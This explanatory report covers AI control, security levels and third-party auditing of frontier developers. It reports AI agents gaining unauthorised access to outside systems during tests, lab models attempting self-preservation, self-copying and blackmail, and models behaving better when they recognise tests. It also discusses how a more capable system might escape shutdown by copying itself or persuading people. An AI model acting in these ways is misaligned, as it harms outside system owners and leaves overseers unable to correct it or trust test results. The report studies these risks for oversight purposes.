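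Focusing on the speed of a halt can distract from slower steps, such as noticing the fault. Suppose a faulty agent makes ten wrong payments a minute and nobody notices for three hours. By then it has made 1,800, and it makes about six more during a 35-second halt. An instant halt would prevent only those six, whereas halving the detection time would prevent 900. OpenAI's effort to cut the 35 seconds to zero may be worthwhile for very fast systems, but for most misbehaviour the time between the first harmful action and the order to halt deserves more attention.

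OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, with more serious consequences. Monitoring was turned off, so OpenAI was relying heavily on isolation to contain the agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that isolation alone is not enough for highly capable models. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors them in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools.

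The response gives a rare indication of what control costs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the incident. The new security controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. A large developer can absorb such costs more easily than a small business that runs a few agents. If a rule required the same monitoring of everyone, the small business might have to either give up its agents or ignore the rule.

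The incident shows that the organisation able to stop AI agents may not be the one they harm. OpenAI could stop its agents, but Hugging Face would still need to be told what they had seen or changed. Across an ecosystem, time to detection should therefore include the time it takes to warn the people affected. One incident is not enough to establish how quickly companies usually detect such problems.

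### Models that nobody can recall

Control Room works because every research job requires permission. A downloaded open-weight model can run without permission from its developer because no request passes through the developer's servers. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A website that hosts the model can delete the files, which prevents new downloads there but does not affect existing copies.

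Releasing a model's weights openly mainly removes the one control point that could have reached every copy, but others remain. A bank that runs an open-weight model can stop its own assistant as easily as a bank that rents a closed model, and it can also register its agents. A cloud provider can shut down copies that run on its machines. Researchers are also developing chips that can prove what software they are running, and hidden marks that help identify a model's origin, though determined users may get round these marks and modifying the model may weaken them.

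The 2026 Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, depending on the capability. If the gap stays that size, a dangerous ability that developers can now switch off on their own servers will exist within a year in open-weight models, and developers can't switch off copies that others have downloaded. The halt order in the earlier example would become less effective over time even if every company improved its systems, because more of the capable agents could run on models that no supplier can shut down.

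A developer can therefore control all copies of an open-weight model only until it releases the weights. Before release, it can filter dangerous material out of the training data, which the Consensus considers the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards. It can also retrain the model for harmful purposes in a closed test to see what others might do with it. Testing only the ordinary version would miss this, since a criminal has no reason to leave the safeguards in place.

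### Can people control systems far more capable than themselves?

All five measures assume that agents that receive a halt order will mostly obey it. Some researchers argue that this assumption will fail for systems much more capable than people. In 2020 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody has shown that such systems can be controlled, and that there are good reasons to think they can't be.

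Yampolskiy illustrates the problem with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. One that interprets the order more sensibly pulls over at the first safe place. A car that tries to work out what the passenger really wants might drive on to a rest stop, and one with full discretion might decide where the passenger ought to go. As the car's judgement replaces the passenger's, the ride may become safer, but the passenger has less control. Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have complete safety and complete control at once.

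He also argues on logical grounds that no machine can follow every possible order, because a machine ordered to disobey would have to disobey in order to obey. This is true but proves little about off-switches, which do not require a machine to carry out contradictory orders. ISO/IEC's definition of a system that is out of control refers only to its failure to receive or execute *feasible* instructions.

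Yampolskiy's argument about the limits of verification is more serious. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. The usual reply is that engineers can choose to build only programs whose relevant behaviour they can prove. That reply works in principle, but developers do not build today's most capable models this way, and the Singapore Consensus acknowledges that such methods are not yet practical for such models.

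Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in 2025 that meaningful control requires that people can understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He gave three reasons why people could not do this with a superintelligent system. Trying to control it would put them in a contest with a faster and better strategist. Even a well-meaning system would think too quickly and deeply for them to supervise. And competition would push companies and governments to hand over more decisions and weaken their safeguards.

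Speed is the easiest of these to make concrete. If a system worked 50 times as fast as its overseers, the two and a half hours that OpenAI's staff needed in September would give it the equivalent of more than five days' work. Even a halt that took only 35 seconds would give it the equivalent of almost half an hour.

Some researchers reply that AI could help people supervise such a system. Trusted, weaker AI systems could monitor a stronger one at machine speed, two systems could debate while a person judges, or an AI that makes predictions but pursues no goals could block dangerous actions. The Singapore Consensus includes all three in its research priorities, but warns that debate and similar methods might not work for superhuman systems and that nobody can yet verify the AI overseers.

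Another reply is that people can shut down a system without understanding it, for instance by cutting the power to its data centre. This works as long as the system runs only in that data centre and someone is willing to act. Aguirre argues that a far more capable system could undermine both conditions, for example by copying itself elsewhere or persuading people not to intervene.

Experiments so far do not settle whether people could control a much more capable AI system. Under particular laboratory conditions, models have attempted to preserve themselves, copy themselves out of their environment and blackmail people. These results make concern about losing control harder to dismiss, but they come from systems that people can still switch off. Yampolskiy and Aguirre have not proved that control is impossible in every case, and their critics have not shown that it would work on a much more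 capable system. Since a failure could be permanent, the burden of proof should fall on anyone who proposes to build such a system. Aguirre concludes that nobody should build one until they can show that it would remain under control.

Ordering cooperative agents to halt in a drill provides little evidence about agents that might resist. Some models can recognise when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), and might stop when ordered during a drill but not afterwards. OpenAI tries to test for resistance by having teams of its strongest models attempt to escape their containment or contact agents they should be isolated from. If they fail, that is useful evidence about models of similar ability, but the next generation will need a new test.

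## How is security assessed across an ecosystem?

Control over an AI ecosystem depends on security, because a halt order cannot stop a stolen copy of a model. Each party's security depends partly on its suppliers.

### Following the chain

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The developer and any data centre that holds a copy are responsible for protecting them. A thief could run the model without monitoring and retrain it to drop its safeguards, and the people harmed might have no connection with the developer or its customers. An intruder who altered the weights would change the behaviour of every product built on them.

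Training data is also mainly the developer's responsibility, because a deployer such as Starling never sees it. Corrupted examples in that data could affect every deployer that uses the model. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting the most advanced models, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose that developers isolate outside data until both software and a person have checked it. They acknowledge that the best available checks are not enough against sophisticated attackers.

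Responsibility for securing software components passes from their maintainers to the organisations that use them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting internet traffic. In 2014 OpenSSL's maintainers disclosed a serious flaw called Heartbleed, and many systems remained exposed long after a fix was available because each organisation had to install it. With cloud services, the provider protects the machines and the deployer controls who can access its account. A deployer's mistake mostly exposes its own data and customers, whereas a breach of the provider could expose many deployers.

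The supplier of a connected tool and the company that connects it share responsibility for the tool. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The owners of those systems had no part in the tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a third party's misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet.

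Whoever issues an agent's credential is responsible for it, but an intruder who stole it could act as the agent at every service that accepts it. Credentials issued to people carry a similar risk. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model.

After an incident, it may be hard to establish who had a duty to prevent it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts. They found that laws assign duties to roles such as provider and deployer, but one agent's task may use a model, plugins and outside services that belong to different parties.

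### RAND's five levels

Developers and assessors now use a common security scale from RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights from theft. RAND listed 38 methods of attack and, with the help of more than 30 experts, estimated which of five classes of attacker could use each one. It then assigned each defence to one of five security levels (SLs), according to the weakest class of attacker that could use the method it counters. Each level includes all the defences from the levels below it.

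| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What it requires of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The company checks the reputation of software before using it |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | The company reviews its suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Suppliers' security matches the company's own |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Only approved software runs, and it meets a standard for how it was built |
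| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Software and hardware come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024 and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. A claim to have reached SL2 is therefore much easier to check than a claim to SL4.

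Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A company with SL4 network defences but poor staff vetting could still lose its model weights to a bribed employee, so an assessor should look for the least protected route to the weights rather than average the scores.

The levels also cover only part of the chain, since they address theft but not tampering, service interruptions or misuse by customers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds five similar levels for the methods and know-how behind a model, which are harder to contain because someone can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. Neither scale would help much in assessing Starling, which runs an assistant but has no weights of its own to guard.

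### What levels have developers reached?

In *Security*, a conference talk in May 2025, the security researcher Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much lower (Thiergart, 2025). This was a personal estimate, since no company had published its level. According to its own report, Anthropic introduced protections against non-state attackers that same month, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic's promise covered attacks by corporate espionage teams, including any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and doubts that the company could keep it.

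By 2026, Attack Surface AI judged the leading companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It found some SL4 measures at Anthropic, such as allowing only approved programs to run. But SL4 requires hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, and Anthropic enforced its limit through the network. Like Thiergart's estimate, this is an outsider's judgement based largely on what companies choose to publish.

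Developers say more about the security levels they are aiming for. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, though AI Lab Watch complains that it lacks the details that would make the plans credible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this level on its own, arguing that if careful developers stopped to add protections while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

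Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Developers would keep the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection, in buildings that take years to plan. In May 2026, however, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. If both are right, the models that most need SL5 may be developed before the buildings needed to protect them are ready.

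### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

The 2026 Singapore Consensus states that new AI models have abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Bengio and colleagues don't name the software in that summary. Most of the flaws were presumably there already, but people can now find them more quickly, whether they intend to fix them or exploit them.

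Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start when tests showed that its Mythos 5 model was much better than earlier models at offensive hacking. It withheld the model from general release and launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. The public later received Fable 5, which rud.is (2026) describes as having identical weights but broader filters against misuse. OpenAI likewise offers vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions on security work. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do share weights, anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5. The defenders' head start therefore depends on the protections that RAND's levels describe.

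The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds growing evidence, mostly from AI companies' own analyses, that attackers are also using AI in real cyberattacks. According to Attack Surface AI, the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and confirmation that someone can exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026.

Finding more flaws helps defenders only if they can keep up with the repairs. Suppose the maintainers of a program can fix 12 flaws a month and used to receive 10 reports. If reports rose by 1,000%, to 110 a month, the backlog would grow by 98 each month. Security could therefore improve or worsen as more vulnerabilities are found, depending on how quickly fixes reach users.

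### One faulty tool and 400 companies

An invented example shows how to measure this across many companies. Suppose 400 companies connect their AI assistants to email through one supplier's tool, and a researcher publishes a flaw in it. The supplier needs two days to write a fix. Once it is ready, 240 companies install it after one day, 120 after a week and 40 after 30 days. Their total exposure, in company-days, is

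(400 × 2) + (240 × 1) + (120 × 7) + (40 × 30) = 3,080

The median company is exposed for only three days, but the slowest tenth accounts for about 42% of total exposure. Exposure would fall by 400 company-days if the supplier wrote its fix in half the time, and by 920 if the slowest 40 companies installed it within a week. Assessors should therefore report how long the slowest companies take to patch, as well as the median.

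If attackers need only ten hours, all 400 companies are vulnerable before a fix exists. They could disconnect the tool, but they would be without it for at least 38 hours. If the supplier ran the tool on its own servers, one repair would protect everyone at once and cut the total to 800 company-days. However, a single break-in there could reach all 400 companies.

The number of services that depend on a component shows which flaws are most urgent, but counting only direct customers can greatly understate that number. If three platforms use a component and each serves 500 different companies, the component has three direct users and 1,500 indirect ones. The indirect users may not know that they depend on it.

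"Least privilege" means that each person, program or agent has only the access its work requires. Suppose the assistants need one shared mailbox, but only 100 of the 400 companies limit the tool to that mailbox, and the rest let it read everyone's email. Coverage of least privilege is then 25%. The flaw exposes all 400 companies, but the 100 that limit access can lose only the contents of one mailbox. An assessor could estimate coverage by comparing the permissions each agent holds with those it used over several months, allowing for permissions kept for emergencies.

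Time to detection also matters for halting agents, but it is harder to measure for intrusions because undiscovered ones cannot be timed. An average based on known cases will probably be too short. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go unnoticed for years. Companies can get fairer figures by hiring testers to break in without warning the security staff, and counting the attempts staff miss as well as timing those they catch.

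Limits on outgoing data make slow detection less dangerous, up to a point. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and data can leave at only one megabyte a second, copying them takes about 11.6 days. A company that notices within a week would lose only part of the file. But some security lapses go unnoticed for much longer. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest of Anthropic's testing incidents went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic replies, in effect, that it ran the tests apart from its sensitive systems and deliberately without the usual monitoring, and that it stopped all such tests on the day its review found the problem. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how fast Anthropic would notice a thief near its weights. However, the outsiders whose systems the models entered had no warning during those three months.

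### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's internal systems under a bug-bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its security. Cathedral's agents got in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, salary details and staff messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

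Cathedral presented this as a warning to every American company that ordinary office software can expose even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to some sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records of certain customers and partners. The intruders did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

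The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it minimised its access to data, in line with industry practice, according to Inc. Russia, which cites The Washington Post. Both companies have a commercial interest in their accounts, because Cathedral sells security services to the American government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

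The 12 hours may be weaker evidence about AI than the headlines suggested. Cathedral's researchers had spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then deployed agents and targeted outside suppliers instead. Because they changed the method and the target together, nobody can tell how much of the speed came from the agents. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, examined the findings and called them serious. Stamos saw both a gap in how Anthropic handles outside software and a problem that the whole industry shares.

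Anthropic passed this test if only the safety of its weights is considered. But the staff messages that Cathedral reached included discussion of the company's most advanced models, which is the kind of know-how that RAND's newer levels are meant to protect. RAND also expects suppliers at SL3 to be as secure as the company itself, so the intrusion counts against Anthropic there.

Many other companies use the same flawed software. Cathedral notified the suppliers, and there is no sign that anyone else exploited the flaws. Anthropic switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed their repairs, as RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* also reports. The 400 companies in the example faced the same choice. Most of the suppliers' other customers could not have made that choice, because they had no break-in report of their own and Cathedral withheld the suppliers' names for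 security reasons.

### Secrecy and accountability

Such secrecy protects customers while a flaw is unfixed, but it also prevents them from checking whether they were at risk. Developers face the same conflict when deciding what to disclose about their own defences. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details to avoid telling attackers too much about the company's current protections. This reason is legitimate, but a company with weak protections could give it too.

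One remedy is to show a few outsiders what the public cannot see. Anthropic says in its policy that it will acknowledge each redaction in its public risk reports and try to give a brief reason for it. Outside reviewers are to receive nearly complete versions and say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. A full review is required only if the model covered can automate AI research and the report leaves out information that matters to judging the risk. Anthropic's own executives, board or trust decide whether a report meets those conditions.

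Secure facilities could allow assessors to examine evidence on site without taking files away. Bengio and colleagues list secure infrastructure for evaluations among their research priorities. Very strict security can also make such visits harder. The SL5 draft would let only people with the highest internal clearance enter sensitive areas unescorted, and the company's own security chief would accredit the building. Assessors might then need permission from the person whose work they are assessing. An outside body could remove this conflict of interest by clearing the assessors and accrediting the building.

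Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered audit trails for logs that contain private data, so that an investigator can see who approved an agent's action without reading, for example, a patient's medical history.

Companies could also publish results without revealing how their defences work. For example, they could report the share of test break-ins that staff detected last year, or how long the slowest tenth of systems took to install urgent fixes. These figures would be quite useful to customers but of little use to attackers. A very bad figure might still attract attackers, so a company could report it to a regulator at once and to the public after repairs. Companies could disclose suppliers' names on the same schedule, so that other users of the software that Cathedral exploited could check their own records.

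## What can independent auditors establish?

A company that publishes figures about its own security, reliability or control is assessing itself. In an audit, an independent party assesses claims and practices against a stated standard, which lets outsiders rely on evidence they cannot see themselves. How far they should rely on the audit depends on what the auditor could examine and who could change the report before publication.

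### From a claim to a repair

OpenAI claims that it can stop the model output of any research job within 35 seconds. To test such a claim, an auditor first has to turn it into a standard that the company could fail, for example by settling whether "any" job includes those that contractors run. If the standard is that at least 99% of jobs stop within 35 seconds of the order, the auditor could halt 300 jobs chosen at random. If all of them stopped in time, the auditor could be about 95% confident that the company met the standard.

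The result means little if the company picks the 300 jobs, because it could leave out the awkward ones. The auditor needs the full list and a way to check that it is complete, such as comparing it with records of which chips were busy. Interviews cover what the test cannot. If the night staff say they would never halt an expensive job without waking a manager, the company may be slow to use a switch that works.

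Auditors should state the evidence for a finding and how confident they are in it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that companies be allowed to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusions. The public may get a summary or a redacted version, while the board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full report. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could also judge what the redactions would withhold from the public.

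After publication, the company should fix the faults and the auditor should test again. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. AALs grade how much the auditor was able to establish, whereas RAND's security levels grade a company's defences. A high-level audit could therefore find that a company's security is poor.

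**AAL-1** corresponds to best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and assesses mainly one system. A reader can conclude that this system behaved as reported under the test conditions, but must still trust that the company supplied the right system, withheld nothing important, and takes as much care with its unreleased models.

At **AAL-2**, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. A reader can draw conclusions about the company's practices, including how it uses models internally, as well as its products. But the reader has to trust that the records are genuine and reasonably complete.

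An AAL-3 audit would rely on fewer unchecked assumptions and cover more of the company's systems and procedures. A company determined to deceive its auditor might still succeed, because Brundage and colleagues promise protection against that only at the highest level.

AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any deception serious enough to affect the findings. Readers would then mostly need to trust the auditor's competence and honesty, and to know that nothing important had changed since the audit.

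Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so auditors today have to assume that the company is honest with them, and anyone who reads their audits is assuming it too. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Some contributors to the proposal are employed by METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work from it, but this does not make the levels less useful.

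### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page report on the risks from its models published in August 2026, deals in part with misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several milder kinds of misalignment. It rated the overall risk as low. The rating in its previous report was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

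METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and had no tests or interviews of their own. They call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions.

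METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Similarly, a bank might consider a new clerk low-risk because the clerk cannot move large sums, without knowing whether the clerk is honest. METR's judgement would no longer hold for a sufficiently capable model, just as the bank's would no longer hold if the clerk were given more authority.

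Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Reassuring results are weak evidence if the methods would have produced them either way. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a light review of one document thus gave outsiders information that was not in the published report.

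METR had much better access for a separate study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

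In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but added that the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Deeper access makes this kind of specific disagreement possible. However, readers of the October review could follow almost all of METR's reasoning, though the evidence was rather thin. In November METR had far richer evidence, but readers could check less of it.

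### When a model recognises the test

Many findings about misalignment rest on tests in which a model has a chance to misbehave. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, notes that it is hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Evaluation awareness makes this harder. A model may detect a test from clues such as stock names for the people in a scenario or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to cheat. If it then behaves better, the test will make it look safer than it is. The model need not intend to deceive, since it may have learned in training to be careful in situations that look like tests.

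Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real jobs but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. It will then misbehave in only 0.1% of tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, an auditor would need about 3,000 tests, instead of the 300 that would be enough if the model recognised none of them. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough. An auditor who does not know how often the model recognises tests cannot correct for the effect.

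METR (2026) raised this problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main objection was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

Auditors can supplement tests by reading records of a model's ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise, or the reasoning it writes before it acts, although it may leave things out. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings and may find signs that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. A developer can also train a model to misbehave and see whether the auditor's methods catch it. If they don't, finding no problems in another model is only weak evidence that it behaves well.

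Experience after release is also useful. METR said in March that it was more confident in its conclusion because Claude Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Five months later, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a security test in January. Because this happened in a test, it does not contradict METR's statement about public use, but it does show that an absence of known incidents depends on how thoroughly someone has looked.

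An audit can expose a problem before the auditor has read anything, because the company has to gather its records. Anthropic found the January incident when staff gathering material for METR came across a set of records that its first search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That search had used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts. After finding the incident, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no further cases of similar severity.

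### OpenAI's outside assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on Transluce's own account and the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

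| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, and records of flagged behaviour | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
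| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding results | Saved versions of the model, and records of its training, tests and monitoring | The assessment covers one run, and a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited reasoning and selected tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
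| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

The rule on employees' statements could matter a great deal. If an engineer told Apollo that staff routinely ignore a certain alarm, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found proof elsewhere, such as in the logs. Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

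*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on their requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. A larger assessment is due in early 2027.

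Critics consider this a retreat from Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often choose which employees the assessors speak to, and that the four organisations work under very different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' announcements support most of these points. thezvi welcomes the agreements but says none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. None of the agreements would cover an audit of the 35-second halt, for example.

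Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model design. The light review in October was done under the older terms, which included a veto.

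### Registration without a duty to be audited

All these agreements are contracts that the companies chose to sign. Two California measures from September 2026 deal with the auditors. AB 1405 provides for AI auditors to register with the state and for rules on their independence from the companies they audit. SB 813 provides for voluntary credentials for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that certify models against specific claims or requirements. Neither measure requires developers to have an audit.

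Registration helps customers identify auditors, which is useful in a new market, but it does not show that the auditors' work is good. Because verification is voluntary, developers with weak safeguards can choose not to apply. Certificates will then go mostly to companies that expected to pass, and a missing certificate could mean either that a company would have failed or just that it never applied.

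Protection from liability could encourage companies to seek certification voluntarily. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have given a developer some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage if an approved body had certified its model. This protection would also shift some of the risk to injured people, who may find it harder to win compensation because a verifier missed something. A certificate without special legal force could still help a developer show that it had taken care, but a court could examine how thorough the verification was.

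### Can an auditor stay independent of a company it needs?

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to please that company. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also call for other ways to pay for audits. For example, all developers could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign the auditors.

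In the current agreements, auditors' dependence on access is a bigger problem than payment. METR is funded by donations and takes no fee, and Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI. But both need the companies' permission to do their work, and METR also receives free use of the models it studies. An evaluator that offends a developer could lose its access, which may be harder to replace than a fee. Transluce's promise to publish OpenAI's refusals partly addresses this, because OpenAI would find it harder to restrict the work quietly.

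SE Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

The October review is some evidence against capture, because METR severely criticised Anthropic's methods even though Anthropic could have vetoed the text. But METR still agreed with the company's overall conclusion, and outsiders cannot tell whether a more distant reviewer would have done so. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees company accountants in the United States. This would help with SE Gyges's objection if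 the new body did not recruit from the same small circle.

The small size of audit teams is another difficulty. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, though he still prefers the arrangement to having none. John Strand, who runs a security firm, calls it the best news of the week and hopes it becomes standard. The volume of records supports Krell's point. Six people each reading 200 transcripts a day would need about 30 working years to read the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed for Anthropic.

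Auditors therefore have to let AI do much of the reading. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They relied heavily on AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. An auditor who uses the developer's own model for this also risks sharing its blind spots.

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) focuses more on what auditors look for. It warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people and protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do. An accurate audit can still mislead the public if people think it covered more than it did. Brundage and colleagues would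 have audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. The four assessments at OpenAI deal mostly with unintended behaviour.

An auditor also cannot order a developer to fix a problem. METR could call Anthropic's report inadequate, but it could not require a better one or delay the next model. Publicity creates some pressure, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers and government buyers could demand audits. A hospital that refuses to buy an unaudited model influences a developer more than published criticism does. But buyers can apply this pressure only to products they want to buy, and some of the greatest risks come from models that developers use internally.

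### From auditing a firm to auditing its connections

Audits of individual developers can miss faults that those developers share. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest to a wider view, assessing the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all within one month. Readers can use it to compare the four companies, but a comparison does not show what connects them.

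All four incidents in Anthropic's security tests happened in tests built by the same outside partner. ITPro has since named the testing firm Irregular as the source of misconfigurations that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. An auditor working only at Anthropic could find a contractor's mistake, but would need the other companies' records to see that they had been exposed through the same contractor. If each company had redacted the supplier's name from its report, the three errors would have seemed unrelated.

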